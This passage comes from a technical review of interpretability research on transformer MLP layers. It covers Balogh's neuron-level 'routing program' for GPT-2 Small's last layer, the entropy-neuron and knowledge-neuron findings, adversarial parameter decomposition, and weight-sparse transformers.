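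Most communities also reveal little about any one layer. The six "an" neurons lie in six different layers, so they show how layers reinforce one another but not how neurons in the same layer combine. The arithmetic communities are more informative because the eight addition neurons lie in two layers and the 42 multiplication neurons in four. Shilov and colleagues left out the model's last two layers because the attributions there were spread over more neurons, even on a single passage. Balogh's proposed routing program is for the last MLP layer of GPT-2 Small.

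## The view that a layer runs a routing program: the last MLP layer of GPT-2 Small

In *The Discrete Charm of the MLP* (March 2026), Balogh first looks for the tokens on which this layer does something that a much simpler layer could not do, and then for neurons that behave differently on those tokens. In *Darkness Visible* (April 2026), he turns the result into a short program with 27 named neurons. The program is meant to cover the whole layer on every token, unlike a circuit traced from one output. It is one author's work on one small model, and he tested it almost entirely on Wikipedia articles.

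### Ranking tokens by what a linear map misses

Balogh ran 500,000 tokens through GPT-2 Small and recorded the layer's input x and output y for each. Using least squares, he found the matrix W and offset b that bring Wx + b as close as possible to y on average. The leftover is

δ = y − (Wx + b)

The two-neuron layer that returns x unchanged would have no leftover on any input, but the one that computes |x| would have a large leftover because no straight line fits its V-shaped graph.

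He then ranked the tokens by the length of δ and compared the 25 percent with the shortest δ to the 5 percent with the longest. For each of the 3,072 neurons, he counted how often it fired in each group, meaning that its activation exceeded 0.1. Eight neurons stood out, and seven of them, the consensus neurons, fired on 75 to 99 percent of the tokens with a short δ but on only 16 to 26 percent of those with a long one. The eighth, neuron 2123, fired on 0.4 percent of the tokens with a short δ and 80.7 percent of those with a long one. Balogh calls it the exception handler, after the part of a program that takes over when the normal procedure fails.

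A large leftover does not necessarily matter for the prediction. A companion paper, *Half the Nonlinearity Is Wasted* (Balogh, 2026), measured how much predictions worsened when layers were replaced with their linear fits. In GPT-2 Medium, the next larger model, replacing the last MLP layer raised perplexity by 12.3 percent, while replacing a middle layer usually raised it by less than 3.5 percent. It was hard to tell in advance which tokens would be predicted worse. The paper lists 221 words and word pieces on which the linear version of one middle layer did badly, but the harm to them in other Wikipedia articles had a correlation of only 0.04 with the harm measured earlier. Even a classifier with access to the last layer's full input ranked a badly affected token above a mildly affected one only 61 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. The firing of a few neurons could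 therefore track the size of the leftover closely and still be a poor predictor of where the nonlinearity helps.

### Consensus and exception

Balogh assigned each token a level from 0 to 7, equal to the number of consensus neurons that fire on it. For each level, he measured how often neuron 2123 fired, how long the layer's output vector was, and how much perplexity rose when he set the whole layer's output to zero on those tokens.

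| Consensus neurons firing | Share of tokens | Neuron 2123 fires | Output norm | Perplexity without the layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.3% | 94.7% | 194 | +43.3% |
| 1 | 3.8% | 83.6% | 156 | +32.6% |
| 2 | 3.8% | 56.5% | 126 | +31.6% |
| 3 | 5.2% | 24.4% | 102 | +26.7% |
| 4 | 10.6% | 10.3% | 89 | +19.1% |
| 5 | 19.1% | 4.5% | 82 | +17.6% |
| 6 | 29.2% | 1.4% | 76 | +14.7% |
| 7 | 25.9% | 0.5% | 70 | +10.1% |

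Balogh compares the seven neurons to a quorum, a group that must agree before a default action goes ahead. He argues that when they agree, the contributions of the layer's 3,072 neurons mostly cancel and the output is close to what a linear map would give. When they don't, the contributions stop cancelling and the output becomes large and specific to the token.

The perplexity column is the strongest evidence in the paper, because it comes from an intervention and the effect falls at every step. The consensus level predicts where the layer matters, but the intervention removes all 3,072 neurons at once, so it can't show that the consensus neurons are the reason.

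To check that the pattern was unusual, Balogh drew 1,000 random groups with the same form: seven neurons that fire on more than half of all tokens, and one that fires on 1 to 10 percent. In the real group, the eighth neuron's firing rate varies by 94 percentage points between the lowest and highest levels, compared with at most 53.5 points in any random group. Only ten random groups had a larger ratio between the output norms at those two levels. He also measured mutual exclusivity, the share of tokens where only one of two neurons fires, out of those where at least one does. Neuron 2123 scores 93 to 98 percent with each consensus neuron, but 220 of the random groups had a higher average than the real group, so Balogh accepts that this figure partly reflects how often the neurons fire. The random groups are also a lenient comparison, because he had picked the real eight for their opposite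 firing patterns.

A second control used a GPT-2 Small with random, untrained weights. Its neuron 2123 fired on about 78 percent of tokens at every level, and the output norm did not vary. The pattern therefore comes from training rather than from the design of the network or the shape of GELU.

### What a feature label leaves out

Balogh uses these results to argue that a list of features would be incomplete even if every label in it were right. A sparse autoencoder might lead someone to label neuron 2123 "ambiguous syntactic context", but the label would omit that the neuron seldom fires together with seven particular others, and that the number of those seven that fire indicates how much the layer changes the prediction. He compares labels to a vocabulary and the relations between neurons to a grammar, and considers research on the two complementary.

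The argument is sound for labels. But the relations Balogh reports are mostly facts about which neurons fire on the same tokens, and anyone could calculate these from the activations used to write the labels. The two-neuron layers that compute |x| and x have identical labels and firing statistics, so by Balogh's own reasoning, a description based on firing patterns can also leave out the operation unless it includes what the neurons write.

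### Switches or curves

Balogh treats the neurons as switches. He follows Claude Shannon, who showed in the 1930s that engineers could analyse relay circuits as logic and ignore the exact currents. In the MLP layer, Balogh thinks the pattern of neurons that are on or off determines whether a token gets nonlinear treatment, but the sizes of their activations still determine how much.

Balogh first tried to describe the leftover with smooth curves. He reduced each input to its 50 most important dimensions, fitted polynomials of degree 2 to 7 to tokens with large leftovers, and tested them on tokens he had held back. At best, they explained 26 percent of the variance in the last layer and 6 percent in a layer two blocks earlier. For the earlier layer, he also clustered the tokens in five ways and fitted each cluster separately, which did no better. Paragraph breaks in the last layer were easier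 to fit, with a cubic explaining 45 percent of the variance. He suggests that this is because a paragraph break sets off a single, consistent pattern of activation.

This failure is weak evidence for switches. The layer is a weighted sum of GELUs, so it is a smooth function, but a low-degree polynomial can easily fail to fit a smooth function with thousands of terms. Balogh also had only about 7,000 tokens to fit, while a full cubic in 50 variables has 23,426 terms.

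His other test compared switches with continuous activations. He replaced eight neurons' activations with ones and zeros and used them to predict whether a token's leftover was in the top quarter. These predictions were right 79.2 percent of the time, compared with 78.8 percent using the full activations. Binarising didn't reduce accuracy, but there was little room for it to fall, since always answering "no" would be right 75 percent of the time. When he predicted the length of the layer's output instead, the full activations explained 36 percent of the variance and the binary ones 22 percent.

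These eight neurons are a different group from the consensus neurons and their exception. Balogh chose them because they distinguish linear tokens from slightly nonlinear ones, and wrote a first piece of pseudocode from their on-off patterns. For example, when neuron 2821 fires and the other seven are silent, the token is usually a function word such as "a", "and" or "is". This pattern was 41 times as common among slightly nonlinear tokens as among linear ones. If neuron 2600 fires as well, the token is typically a pronoun or an auxiliary verb. The March and April programs describe the same layer, but only neuron 2600 appears in both.

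### The program with 27 neurons

The April program consists of the seven consensus neurons and twenty others, including neuron 2123. Balogh sorted the twenty by how often they fire when neuron 2123 fires strongly. In plain words, it runs as follows:

```
count how many of the 7 consensus neurons fire
if neuron 2123 fires strongly (about 11% of tokens):
    Core:             push towards common function words
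    Differentiators:  push down wrong candidates, repair split words
    Specialists:      mark paragraph and clause boundaries
otherwise:
    the layer had better change nothing, but it cannot abstain
on every token:
    about 3,040 other neurons strengthen or weaken
    what attention has already supplied
```

| Group | Neurons | Fire when 2123 fires strongly | Share of output norm on those tokens | Perplexity when zeroed |
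|---|---|---|---|---|
| Core | 5 | 90 to 100% | 54% | +0.2% |
| Differentiators | 10 | 35 to 88% | 23% | +1.3% |
| Specialists | 5 | 14 to 37% | 4% | −0.3% |
| All twenty | 20 | | | +2.1% |

The Core neurons fire almost in unison. Their output vectors favour "the", "in", "and", "a" and the comma, an effect Balogh calls a vocabulary reset. They supply more than half of the output's length but barely affect perplexity on average. He explains this by comparing them to a constant offset that other contributions overwrite. But zeroing the Core raises perplexity by 2.4 percent on tokens where few consensus neurons fire and lowers it by 0.4 percent where many do.

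The Differentiators write less but matter about six times as much. According to Balogh, they are the neurons in the layer that really discriminate between candidates, mainly by lowering the scores of wrong ones. The Specialists include neuron 737, which fires at paragraph breaks. Removing the Specialists slightly improves the predictions, perhaps because the next token at such boundaries is hard to predict and they often push the prediction the wrong way.

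Balogh reports that the groups' outputs add up to the layer's true output almost exactly. This confirms that the code works but is not evidence for the grouping, because the layer's output is a sum over its neurons, and any other way of dividing them would pass the same test.

The "if" condition is also less precise than it looks. For most comparisons in the April paper, Balogh counts a neuron as firing when the absolute value of its activation exceeds 0.1, which includes many activations in GELU's dip below zero. By that count, neuron 2123 fires on 70.9 percent of tokens, and most of the twenty neurons fire about as often when the exception path is inactive as when it is active. He therefore defines the exception path by an activation above 1.0 and gives its frequency as 11.3 percent. In the March paper, however, 11.3 percent is the frequency of activations above 0.1, and activations exceed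 1.0 on only 6.2 percent of tokens.

The consensus neurons also have labels, which Balogh wrote after inspecting the tokens on which each neuron fires. Neuron 2 fires on words such as "and" and "but" in the middle of a clause, and neuron 2600 on dates, names and the dollar sign. Some labels changed between the papers. Neuron 2 went from "general punctuation" to "clausal continuation", and neuron 2460 from "content words" to "relational embedding". In March he warned readers against treating such labels as established facts.

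The remaining neurons, about 99 percent of the layer, have no entries of their own. Balogh describes the result as a readable program attached to an encrypted database and suggests that sparse autoencoders might help with the database.

### When the layer lowers the right answer

The evidence for the "otherwise" branch is a measurement of how the layer changes the probability of the correct next token. Balogh found that the layer adds 0.187 to this probability on average when no consensus neurons fire and 0.014 when four do. It subtracts 0.004 when five fire and 0.020 when all seven do. He concludes that the layer helps when four or fewer fire and does harm when more do.

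That seems to contradict the March result, in which removing the layer made perplexity worse at every level, including the highest. The two papers count firing differently, so their levels don't contain exactly the same tokens, but the results differ mainly because average probability and perplexity measure different things. Suppose that on two tokens the correct answers have probabilities of 0.9 and 0.001 without the layer, and 0.8 and 0.01 with it. Adding the layer lowers the average probability from 0.45 to 0.405 but improves the perplexity from 33 to 11, because perplexity rises sharply when a model gives the correct token almost no chance.

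At high consensus, the layer appears to lower the probability of the correct token somewhat where the model is right and to limit the loss where it is badly wrong. This is useful by the standard language models are trained on, the logarithm of the probability. Balogh proposes skipping the layer on tokens with full consensus, to save computation and improve the predictions, and leaves the effect on overall perplexity for later research. Judging from his March table, skipping it would raise perplexity on those tokens by roughly 10 percent.

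### One token through the program

Balogh follows the prompt "In 1969, astronauts landed on the" through the program. The layer works on the final token, "the", whose residual stream already contains what attention and the earlier layers have added. He adds the groups' outputs to the stream one at a time and converts the stream into a prediction after each step.

1. Before the layer adds anything, the prediction is "moon".
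2. After the Core, the prediction shifts towards "the", although "on the the" is not English.
3. After the Differentiators, wrong candidates lose probability.
4. After the roughly 3,040 other neurons, "moon" is back on top, and the remaining probability has a different distribution.

Ten of 12 prompts followed this course. In the other two, the next token was the beginning of a split word.

Balogh chose the order of the steps. The real layer adds all its neurons' output vectors at once, and if he had added the 3,040 neurons before the Core, the prediction might never have moved towards "the". So the walk shows that the groups push the prediction in different directions on this token, but the model doesn't go through these steps in sequence. Balogh also doesn't report neuron 2123's activation for this prompt, so the example doesn't show which branch of the program applied.

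The final step matters most for judging the program. The part of the layer that the program leaves unexplained restores "moon", while the readable Core has an effect that the rest of the layer has to undo.

### A vote counter, or a volume control

Neuron 2123, whose firing is the program's central condition, has almost no effect by itself. Zeroing it hardly changes perplexity at any consensus level, and Balogh found that forcing it on when the consensus neurons agreed had no measurable effect either. He calls it "diagnostic, not causal", and compares it to a display of the vote count, which can be removed without changing the election. Since neurons in the same layer are not connected, none of them could respond to the outputs of the seven consensus neurons or neuron 2123.

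The branches are also less distinct than those of an "if" statement. Neuron 2123's output vector has a cosine of 0.838 with the average output vector of the consensus neurons, so the exception neuron and the default neurons push in nearly the same direction, but on different inputs.

An earlier study of the same layer, by Stolfo and colleagues, suggests another role for some of these neurons. Four of the six entropy neurons it examined in GPT-2 Small are among Balogh's 27. Neurons 2123 and 2910 belong to his Core, and neurons 584 and 2378 to his Differentiators. Six neurons picked at random from the layer would include any of the 27 about one time in twenty. Neither of Balogh's papers cites the study. *Context Copying Modulation* (2025) explains that the six were chosen for having the least effect on the variance of the token scores. That criterion uses only weights, whereas Balogh sorted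 neurons mainly by when they fire.

Entropy neurons change the model's confidence through the final LayerNorm and barely affect individual scores directly, which could explain how the Core supplies 54 percent of the output's length with so little effect on perplexity. This mechanism also casts doubt on the label "vocabulary reset", at least for neurons 2123 and 2910, because the list of tokens that such a neuron promotes reflects only its small direct effect, not its larger effect through normalisation. Balogh calls neurons 584 and 2378 a "suppression pair", but Stolfo and colleagues found that neuron 2378 works as a hedge, lowering the model's confidence. When they kept the neuron from rising above its normal level while the model read a passage for the second time, the entropy of the predictions fell by up to 70 percent.

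The two studies also differ on what makes neuron 2123 fire. Balogh describes it as detecting tokens where the model is still uncertain about the context, such as fragments of words. Stolfo and colleagues found that attention heads that detect repeated text increase its activation, and that disabling the strongest of these heads lowered it substantially. A model's next-token predictions are unusually confident when a passage repeats. The neuron may respond to both situations, but Balogh's description covers only the uncertain one.

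Zeroing Balogh's groups while the final LayerNorm's divisor is frozen could help decide between the accounts. Freezing the divisor should barely change the effect of zeroing if the groups work by raising and lowering particular tokens, but should remove most of it if they work as a volume control, scaling all the logits together.

Balogh tested the limits of his description with 15 pairs of sentences, such as "After the dog struggled the vet took off the muzzle" and the same sentence with "scratched" instead of "struggled". After "scratched", a reader may take "the vet" as the object and have to reinterpret the sentence at "took". Neuron 2123 responded almost identically to both versions, with average activations of 0.102 and 0.105, and Balogh concludes that it tracks uncertainty about words rather than sentence structure. With so few pairs, the test could have missed a modest difference.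 He also reports that the second version was harder for the model in ten of the 15 pairs, with a median difference of 3.1 bits. But his values for the individual pairs give eight of 15 and a median of 0.3 bits, so they don't support his claim that the model uses the verb's grammar to avoid the confusion.

### "Knowledge neurons"

In 2022, Damai Dai and colleagues reported finding "knowledge neurons" in BERT, an earlier language model. They used integrated gradients to identify the neurons most responsible for particular facts. That year, Kevin Meng and colleagues presented ROME, a method for changing a fact by editing an MLP layer's weights. Both results encouraged the view that MLP layers store facts. Balogh argues that in the last layer of GPT-2 Small, neurons that appear to store facts do something else.

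He applied Dai's method to 20 factual prompts and took the 20 neurons with the highest attributions for each. On average, 7.3 of them were among his 27, compared with 0.18 for neurons chosen at random. He acknowledges that random choice is too easy a comparison, because attribution picks out influential neurons and his 27 are influential. He puts more weight on the fact that eight neurons, including 2910, each appeared in the lists for at least 16 of the 20 prompts. A neuron that stored the capital of France should not also rank near the top for the chemical symbol for gold.

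He then zeroed the 20 neurons for each prompt. The probability of the correct answer rose by 8.0 percentage points on average, and it rose on 17 of the 20 prompts. This counts against the view that the neurons store the fact, because removing them should then have made the correct answer less likely. Balogh's explanation is that these neurons make function words more likely, so removing them raises the probability of the answer supplied by attention. The hedging account predicts the same result, because removing neurons that lower the model's confidence would also raise the probability of an answer that was already likely.

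Balogh also tested whether the roughly 3,040 unexplained neurons could produce facts by themselves. For 160 prompts, he added up their contributions without the rest of the residual stream. The correct token reached the top ten for only 18 prompts. It came first after "300,000 km per", where "second" is nearly the only sensible continuation, but Paris ranked 6,092nd for a prompt about France, and none of the 15 questions about capitals succeeded. He concludes that the layer amplifies answers already present in the stream and rarely retrieves one itself. The test is stronger evidence against the neurons holding a complete copy of each fact than against their making any factual contribution, because a contribution that adjusts an existing prediction need not produce the answer by itself.

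Balogh extends the argument to ROME, suggesting that its edits to MLP weights change routing decisions rather than stored facts, but he did not edit any weights to test this. He also cites research that found that MLP layers in the middle of a model promote correct answers. He reconciles this with his own results by arguing that the last layer receives a nearly finished prediction. If he is right, his experiments do not settle whether earlier layers store facts.

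### Other layers and larger models

The papers differ on how special the last layer is. In March, Balogh reported consensus and exception patterns in six of GPT-2 Small's twelve layers, the first and the last five, with the number of consensus neurons generally increasing towards the end. In April, Balogh reported that no earlier layer has a group that fires together as tightly as the Core, and argued that a readable program forms only at the last opportunity to correct the prediction. But the automatic search behind this comparison also failed to find the Core in the last layer, so it can't show that earlier layers have nothing similar. The highest overlap it found between neurons in the last layer was 0.123, against 0.998 for the Core neurons he had already identified.

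A more basic doubt is that the layer may have to switch sharply because its 3,072 neurons are too few for smoother solutions. Balogh calls this the most important alternative explanation. If it is right, routing should fade in wider layers. He found the pattern absent in GPT-2 Medium, which has 4,096 neurons per layer, and much weaker in GPT-2 Large, which has 5,120.

Those results provide almost no evidence about width, however, because Balogh looked at the neurons with the same numbers as in GPT-2 Small. Neuron 2123 of another model is unrelated to neuron 2123 of GPT-2 Small. In GPT-2 Medium, he also examined the twelfth of 24 layers instead of the last. One would expect to find no pattern there whether or not the model has consensus neurons of its own. A new search of the last layers of both models would test the width hypothesis, which implies that the pattern should weaken, against the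 April paper's prediction that it should reappear.

Nobody appears to have published such a search or a replication in GPT-2 Small. *Transformer MLP Gate Thresholds Are Couplings to a Carried Reference Direction* (Tuomi, 2026) cites Balogh's March paper and reports a related result in Phi-2, which has 2.7 billion parameters. Phi-2's residual stream has an average direction that changes little across ordinary text and keeps most MLP neurons below their firing threshold. When Tuomi removed the stream's component along this direction before the eleventh of the model's 32 layers, the share of activations above 0.5 rose from about 1 percent to nearly 10 percent. Removing an equal amount along a random direction had almost no effect.

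Tuomi thinks this fits Balogh's picture of nearly binary neurons that cross their thresholds together, but did not look for consensus neurons or a routing program. The finding also suggests how coordinated firing could arise without a program. If many neurons respond to one shared direction in their input, a change along it will switch them on or off together, and neurons whose input weights point the opposite way will do the reverse. Seven neurons that usually fire and an eighth that fires when they don't could have input weights pointing opposite ways along such a direction.

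## The view that the weights, not the neurons, should be taken apart

If one direction in the residual stream turns seven neurons on and an eighth off, describing each neuron separately repeats the same fact eight times. One part of the layer's input weights reads that direction and affects all eight neurons, and some researchers want to find such parts directly. They think neurons are the wrong units because one mechanism can use many neurons and one neuron can be part of several mechanisms.

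*Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Lee Sharkey and colleagues, 2025) makes the general argument that a network's mechanisms need not follow its division into neurons, attention heads and layers, because training rewards only its predictions. The activation function makes each neuron a distinct step in the arithmetic, but a neuron need not have a distinct job, and no neuron has one in the network that doubles angles.

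Features from transcoders can spread over many neurons, but they may describe the transcoder rather than the model. Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) point out in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* that a transcoder is a different function from the layer it replaces, and usually a much wider one, so it can compute things in ways the layer could not. They instead divide the model's own weights into pieces that add up to the original weights.

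### Dividing up a weight matrix

Suppose a layer has two neurons that each read the same two numbers from the stream. The first neuron's input weights are (1, 2) and the second's are (2, 1). Each number stands for a different property of the text, and the two properties never occur together. Both neurons fire for both properties, so both look polysemantic. But we can also group the four weights by the number they read. One group feeds the first number to the two neurons with weights 1 and 2, and the other feeds them the second number with weights 2 and 1.

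| | Pieces needed for input (3, 0) | Pieces needed for input (0, 3) |
|---|---|---|
| Matrix divided by neuron | Both | Both |
| Matrix divided by what it reads | First only | Second only |

On the input (3, 0), the second group only multiplies its weights by zero, so removing it changes nothing. Each group matches one property, although neither neuron does.

In a real layer, a piece can read any direction, not just one coordinate. The method writes a matrix W as a sum of very simple matrices:

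W ≈ u₁v₁ᵀ + u₂v₂ᵀ + u₃v₃ᵀ + …

Each term turns an input x into (v·x)u, a multiple of u set by how far x points along v. In W_in, v is a direction in the residual stream and u is a pattern of inputs to the layer's neurons. In W_out, v is a pattern of neuron activations and u is a direction to add to the stream. Dividing the matrix by neuron is the special case in which each pattern has only one nonzero entry. The sum can have more terms than the matrix has rows or columns, so it can separate mechanisms that overlap in superposition.

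### Finding the pieces an input needs

There are infinitely many ways to write a matrix as such a sum. Training looks for one in which each input needs few terms. The original model stays fixed, and each training step goes roughly as follows:

1. A second network, the causal importance function, reads the model's activations and gives each piece a number g between 0 and 1 for each token.
2. The procedure sets each piece's strength to m = g + (1 − g)·r, where r lies between 0 and 1. A piece with g = 1 keeps its full strength, while a piece with g = 0 can have any strength from none to full.
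3. The model runs with these altered weights, and the procedure compares its predictions with the original ones.
4. The procedure adjusts the pieces and the second network to bring the predictions closer together, keep the g values small and keep the sum of the pieces close to the original matrix.

A further penalty discourages pieces that serve several purposes. The penalty for one piece that matters on half of all tokens is slightly larger than the total penalty for two pieces that each matter on a quarter.

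The varying strengths in step 2 rule out decompositions that reproduce the model's predictions without explaining them. Suppose one piece adds 100 along some direction and another adds −100. Removing both changes nothing, but removing only one does, so the method has to count both as important. Without this requirement, one could invent a separate piece for every passage in the training data, mark only that piece as important there, and reproduce every prediction. Bushnaq and colleagues call the result a giant lookup table, which would not explain how the model arrives at its outputs.

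The method has gone through three versions. Dan Braun and colleagues introduced attribution-based parameter decomposition in 2025. It used attributions to estimate which pieces the model needed to process an input. Each piece was as large as the whole model, so a thousand pieces took a thousand times the model's memory. Later that year, Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey published stochastic parameter decomposition, which uses the simple matrices above, trains an importance function and draws r at random. Both studies mainly used toy models.

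Random strengths were not a strict enough test for language models, because random draws seldom produced the most harmful combinations. In decompositions trained this way, a search found combinations that made the predictions worse than random ones. The 2026 version, adversarial parameter decomposition (VPD), therefore also searches for the most damaging values of r during training.

Such a search can also be too strict. Suppose 100 unused pieces each add a little noise, half of them +0.1 and half −0.1. The noise cancels, but an adversary that removes only the negative pieces shifts the total by 5. Bushnaq and colleagues limit this when evaluating a decomposition by making the adversary use the same r values across a whole batch of text. They have no firm answer on how robust a good decomposition needs to be.

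### A language model in 10,000 pieces

The team decomposed a model with four layers and 67 million parameters, which they had trained on the Pile, a large text collection. Its MLP layers have the same dimensions and activation function as those of GPT-2 Small. The team allowed up to 38,912 pieces for the 24 attention and MLP matrices. After the decomposition was trained, 9,972 pieces remained in use, and an average token needed 205 of them.

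The number of pieces seems to depend on the model rather than the researchers' settings. When Bushnaq and colleagues varied how many pieces were allowed, from half to four times the standard amount, the number used stayed between about 6,500 and 7,000, on a slightly different count. Transcoders, by contrast, used nearly all the extra features they were given, often by splitting a broad feature into narrower ones.

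To test whether the pieces reproduce the model, the team removed pieces according to several rules and measured the model's loss under each rule. They also calculated how far into its original training the model had first reached each loss.

| Pieces kept | Loss | Share of training compute |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 2.71 | 100% |
| All pieces | 2.72 | 82% |
| Important pieces, plus the others at random strengths | 2.84 | 27% |
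| Only pieces with importance above 0 | 2.94 | 12% |
| Only pieces with importance above 0.5 | 3.02 | 8% |

In 2024, Bushnaq used a measure to criticize sparse autoencoders. A description that uses only the important pieces does little better on that measure than the autoencoders did. But it covers every attention and MLP layer at once, while an autoencoder usually replaces the activations at one point.

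The adversarial results are mixed too. After 20 steps of searching for harmful strengths, the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the original predictions was 0.83. After 160 steps it was 25, compared with 67 when the team set all the decomposed matrices to zero. Some combinations of supposedly unimportant pieces can therefore still severely disrupt the model's predictions.

VPD's pieces gave a lower loss than transcoders trained in the usual way, for the same number of active parts. That advantage disappeared against transcoders trained, like VPD, to match the model's final predictions. With 16 active features per layer, the best of these raised the loss by about 0.23, compared with 0.42 for VPD. But transcoders trained on the original model's activations worked well only under those conditions. When each had to work with the errors of the ones before it, they raised the loss by about 3, whereas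 VPD's result hardly changed.

### What the pieces reveal about MLP layers

The best evidence that mechanisms span multiple architectural units comes from attention layers. In the model's second attention layer, every piece of the query and key matrices, which determine where the model attends, had weights in more than one head. The evidence for MLP layers is a few case studies and one preliminary measurement.

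In one case, the model had to close the bracket in "< u , v". The largest contributions came from two pieces of W_out, in the third and fourth MLP layers. Removing one piece cut the probability of ">" from 0.547 to 0.158, removing the other cut it to 0.243, and removing both cut it to 0.046. The model shifted towards other closing marks such as ")", so these pieces seem to specify which bracket to close rather than whether to close one. Each piece responds to a pattern across its layer's neurons, which would not appear as a single entry in a list of neurons. But Bushnaq and colleagues compare their pieces with transcoders rather than neurons, so it is unclear whether a few well-described neurons would have given the same explanation.

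A second case shows how much a small circuit can leave out. Given "The princess lost", the model predicts "her" with probability 0.586. The team searched for the smallest set of pieces that would still predict "her" with all the others reduced or removed, and found six, which form two sensible paths. One carries the information that a princess is female forward through attention. The other, in the third MLP layer, responds to the verb "lost" and promotes pronouns. The six pieces alone gave "her" a probability of 0.895, higher than the whole model. But when an adversary set the strengths of the other pieces, the probability fell below 0.0005.

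A search that accounted for the adversary kept 150 pieces, and even these gave only 0.443 under attack. The six pieces can produce "her", but they can't suppress the other predictions that the rest of the model makes. Bushnaq and colleagues expect the same problem whenever researchers look for a circuit using one fixed way of removing everything else. Arora and colleagues also used one fixed replacement, the average, but they chose their neurons by attribution, which is less likely to give a misleading result than a search for the smallest set that works.

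The team also tried editing a piece, on a task they picked because it looked easy. Six pieces of W_out in the third MLP layer were active mainly on the first character of emoticons, such as the colon in ":)". Redirecting the output of one of them towards the letter "o" made the model complete emoticons as surprised faces. A standard finetuning method had fewer side effects than this edit when it was given 947 examples.

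None of these cases explains how pieces combine within a layer. Each neuron still applies its activation function to the sum of its inputs. Suppose one piece of W_in adds 2 to a ReLU neuron's input and another adds −1. The neuron outputs 1, but the pieces would produce 2 and 0 separately. The effect of each piece depends on the other, so dividing the weights does not divide the layer's computation. Bushnaq and colleagues acknowledge that their graphs show how strongly one piece influences another but not the function that connects them.

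To address this gap, they made a preliminary measurement. For each pair of W_in pieces, they multiplied how much the two push the same neurons by how often they are strongly active together. In the first MLP layer, most pairs scored far below a piece paired with itself. High scores appeared mostly within clusters of related pieces and for a few pieces that interact with almost everything. One reason to expect this pattern is that a circuit for the location of the Eiffel Tower would go wrong if it interfered with one for adding months. If the pattern holds up, researchers could study a layer as many small blocks plus a few general pieces. However, the measure ignores effects on the output. They also found so many interactions in the second MLP layer that they suspect the decomposition of that layer is faulty.

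### Training with few connections

Another remedy is to train a model whose weights are easy to take apart. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) trained models similar to GPT-2 on Python code and forced most of their weights to zero (*Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*). After each training step they kept only the largest weights in each matrix, and they gradually reduced the number they kept. In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero.

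A neuron with few connections can't easily take part in many mechanisms. The post *the difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity* explains that the main advantage of weight sparsity is certainty that the model has no interference weights, the large but misleading connections found in ordinary models. This approach keeps neurons as units and simplifies the connections between them, so its success would be evidence against ordinary training rather than against using neurons as units.

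Gao and colleagues wrote 20 tasks in which the model chooses between two next tokens. For each task, they searched for the smallest circuit that could do it with everything outside the circuit fixed at its average. The circuits had about one sixteenth as many connections as those in an ordinary model with the same loss on general code. Removing a circuit severely damaged performance on its task.

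The simplest example is a circuit with 12 nodes and 9 connections that determines whether to close a string with a single or a double quotation mark. In the first MLP layer, one neuron is positive for both kinds of opening mark, while another is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. A later attention head uses the first neuron's signal to find the opening mark and the second's to copy its type. A parts list would label both neurons correctly, but only the connections show how the attention head uses them.

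For another task, the model tracks how deeply a list is nested by averaging an "open bracket" signal over the preceding text. The researchers predicted that a long list would dilute the average and make the model close a nested list with too few brackets. The model made this mistake, and so did ordinary models of similar ability. This is good evidence for the account, but the account leaves out 48 neurons in one MLP layer and 11 attention channels, which have 1,217 connections in total. The MLP layer is therefore the least explained part of the circuit.

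Gao and colleagues estimate that sparse models, whose wiring is easier to read, need 100 to 1,000 times as much compute to train and run as ordinary models of similar ability. For a fixed total number of parameters, making a model sparser shrinks its circuits but worsens its predictions. Widening the model while keeping the same number of nonzero weights gives smaller circuits and better predictions, but the team could not keep circuits legible beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. A year later, *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) still describes that limit as a challenge.

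Removing weights from a finished model would take much less compute, but it doesn't seem to have the same effect. *Sparse but Not Simpler* (2026) tested this on an image model. The pruned model's circuits had fewer weights only because the whole model did, and they contained at least as large a share of the model's weights as before pruning.

Gao and colleagues instead tried to connect a sparse model to an ordinary one. They trained the sparse model together with "bridges", small maps that translate between the two models' activations before every attention and MLP layer. One channel in the sparse model records whether a quotation mark is single or double. They switched it from double to single and translated the change across the bridge, which made the ordinary model much more likely to output a single mark. A similar edit, meant to make the model treat "return True" like "while True" and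 follow it with a colon, had a weaker effect. These results suggest that the models represent some of the same information, but they don't show that the ordinary model's MLP layers process it in the same way.

Even the sparse models' circuits may not match what the models compute. *weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful* reproduces the main results and presents evidence of this mismatch. Gao and colleagues had warned that replacing activations with averages is an imperfect test of faithfulness. The princess example suggests one way such a test can fail, since a search for a small circuit can find one that does the task better than the model by leaving out whatever competes with it.

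In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) studied individual MLP weights without choosing tasks. They set one weight at a time to zero, found the tokens where this changed the predictions most, and had a language model write a short program to recognise such tokens. They then restored the weight only at the tokens the program flagged. A weight passed if this repaired at least 75 percent of the damage and restoring it everywhere else repaired at most 25 percent, averaged over text that the language model had not seen. In OpenAI's sparse model, 15 percent of the nonzero weights passed reliably. In a pair of models trained on simple stories, 9.6 percent passed in the sparse one and 1.5 percent in the ordinary one. Sparse training makes single weights easier to describe, but most of the nonzero weights in the sparse models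 still have no short description that works.

### Are pieces of weights better units than neurons?

The case against neurons would be strongest if different runs of VPD found the same pieces. Bushnaq and colleagues repeated the decomposition with new random seeds and matched each piece to its closest counterpart. The average cosine similarity was 0.52 for the directions the pieces read and 0.48 for the directions they write. For whole pieces, where both directions have to match, it was 0.28. All three figures are well above chance, but features from standard transcoders reached 0.81. The team suggests that a network may have many equally faithful decompositions. If so, a run of VPD could find only one of several valid ways to organise a layer, whereas a model's neurons are the same for everyone who studies it.

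The results also depend on tuning. A new model usually requires adjusting six settings, including the strength of the penalty on importance and the speed of the adversary. The importance function is itself a transformer, with a stream of 2,048 numbers compared with 768 in the model it helps explain. Because this second network determines when each piece matters, people need a description of how it does so before they can predict which pieces the model will use on a new text.

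Such descriptions may not be easier to write for pieces than for neurons. In a test where a language model had to spot the one passage that did not activate a piece, VPD did about as well as standard transcoders, but only after the team ignored importance values below 0.1. One piece in the princess circuit is active on female names and also in scientific writing, and automated labeling found no clear pattern for another. The list isn't much shorter either, with about 10,000 pieces for the whole model compared with 12,288 neurons in its MLP layers. An MLP piece takes 3,840 numbers to write down, more than twice as many as a neuron.

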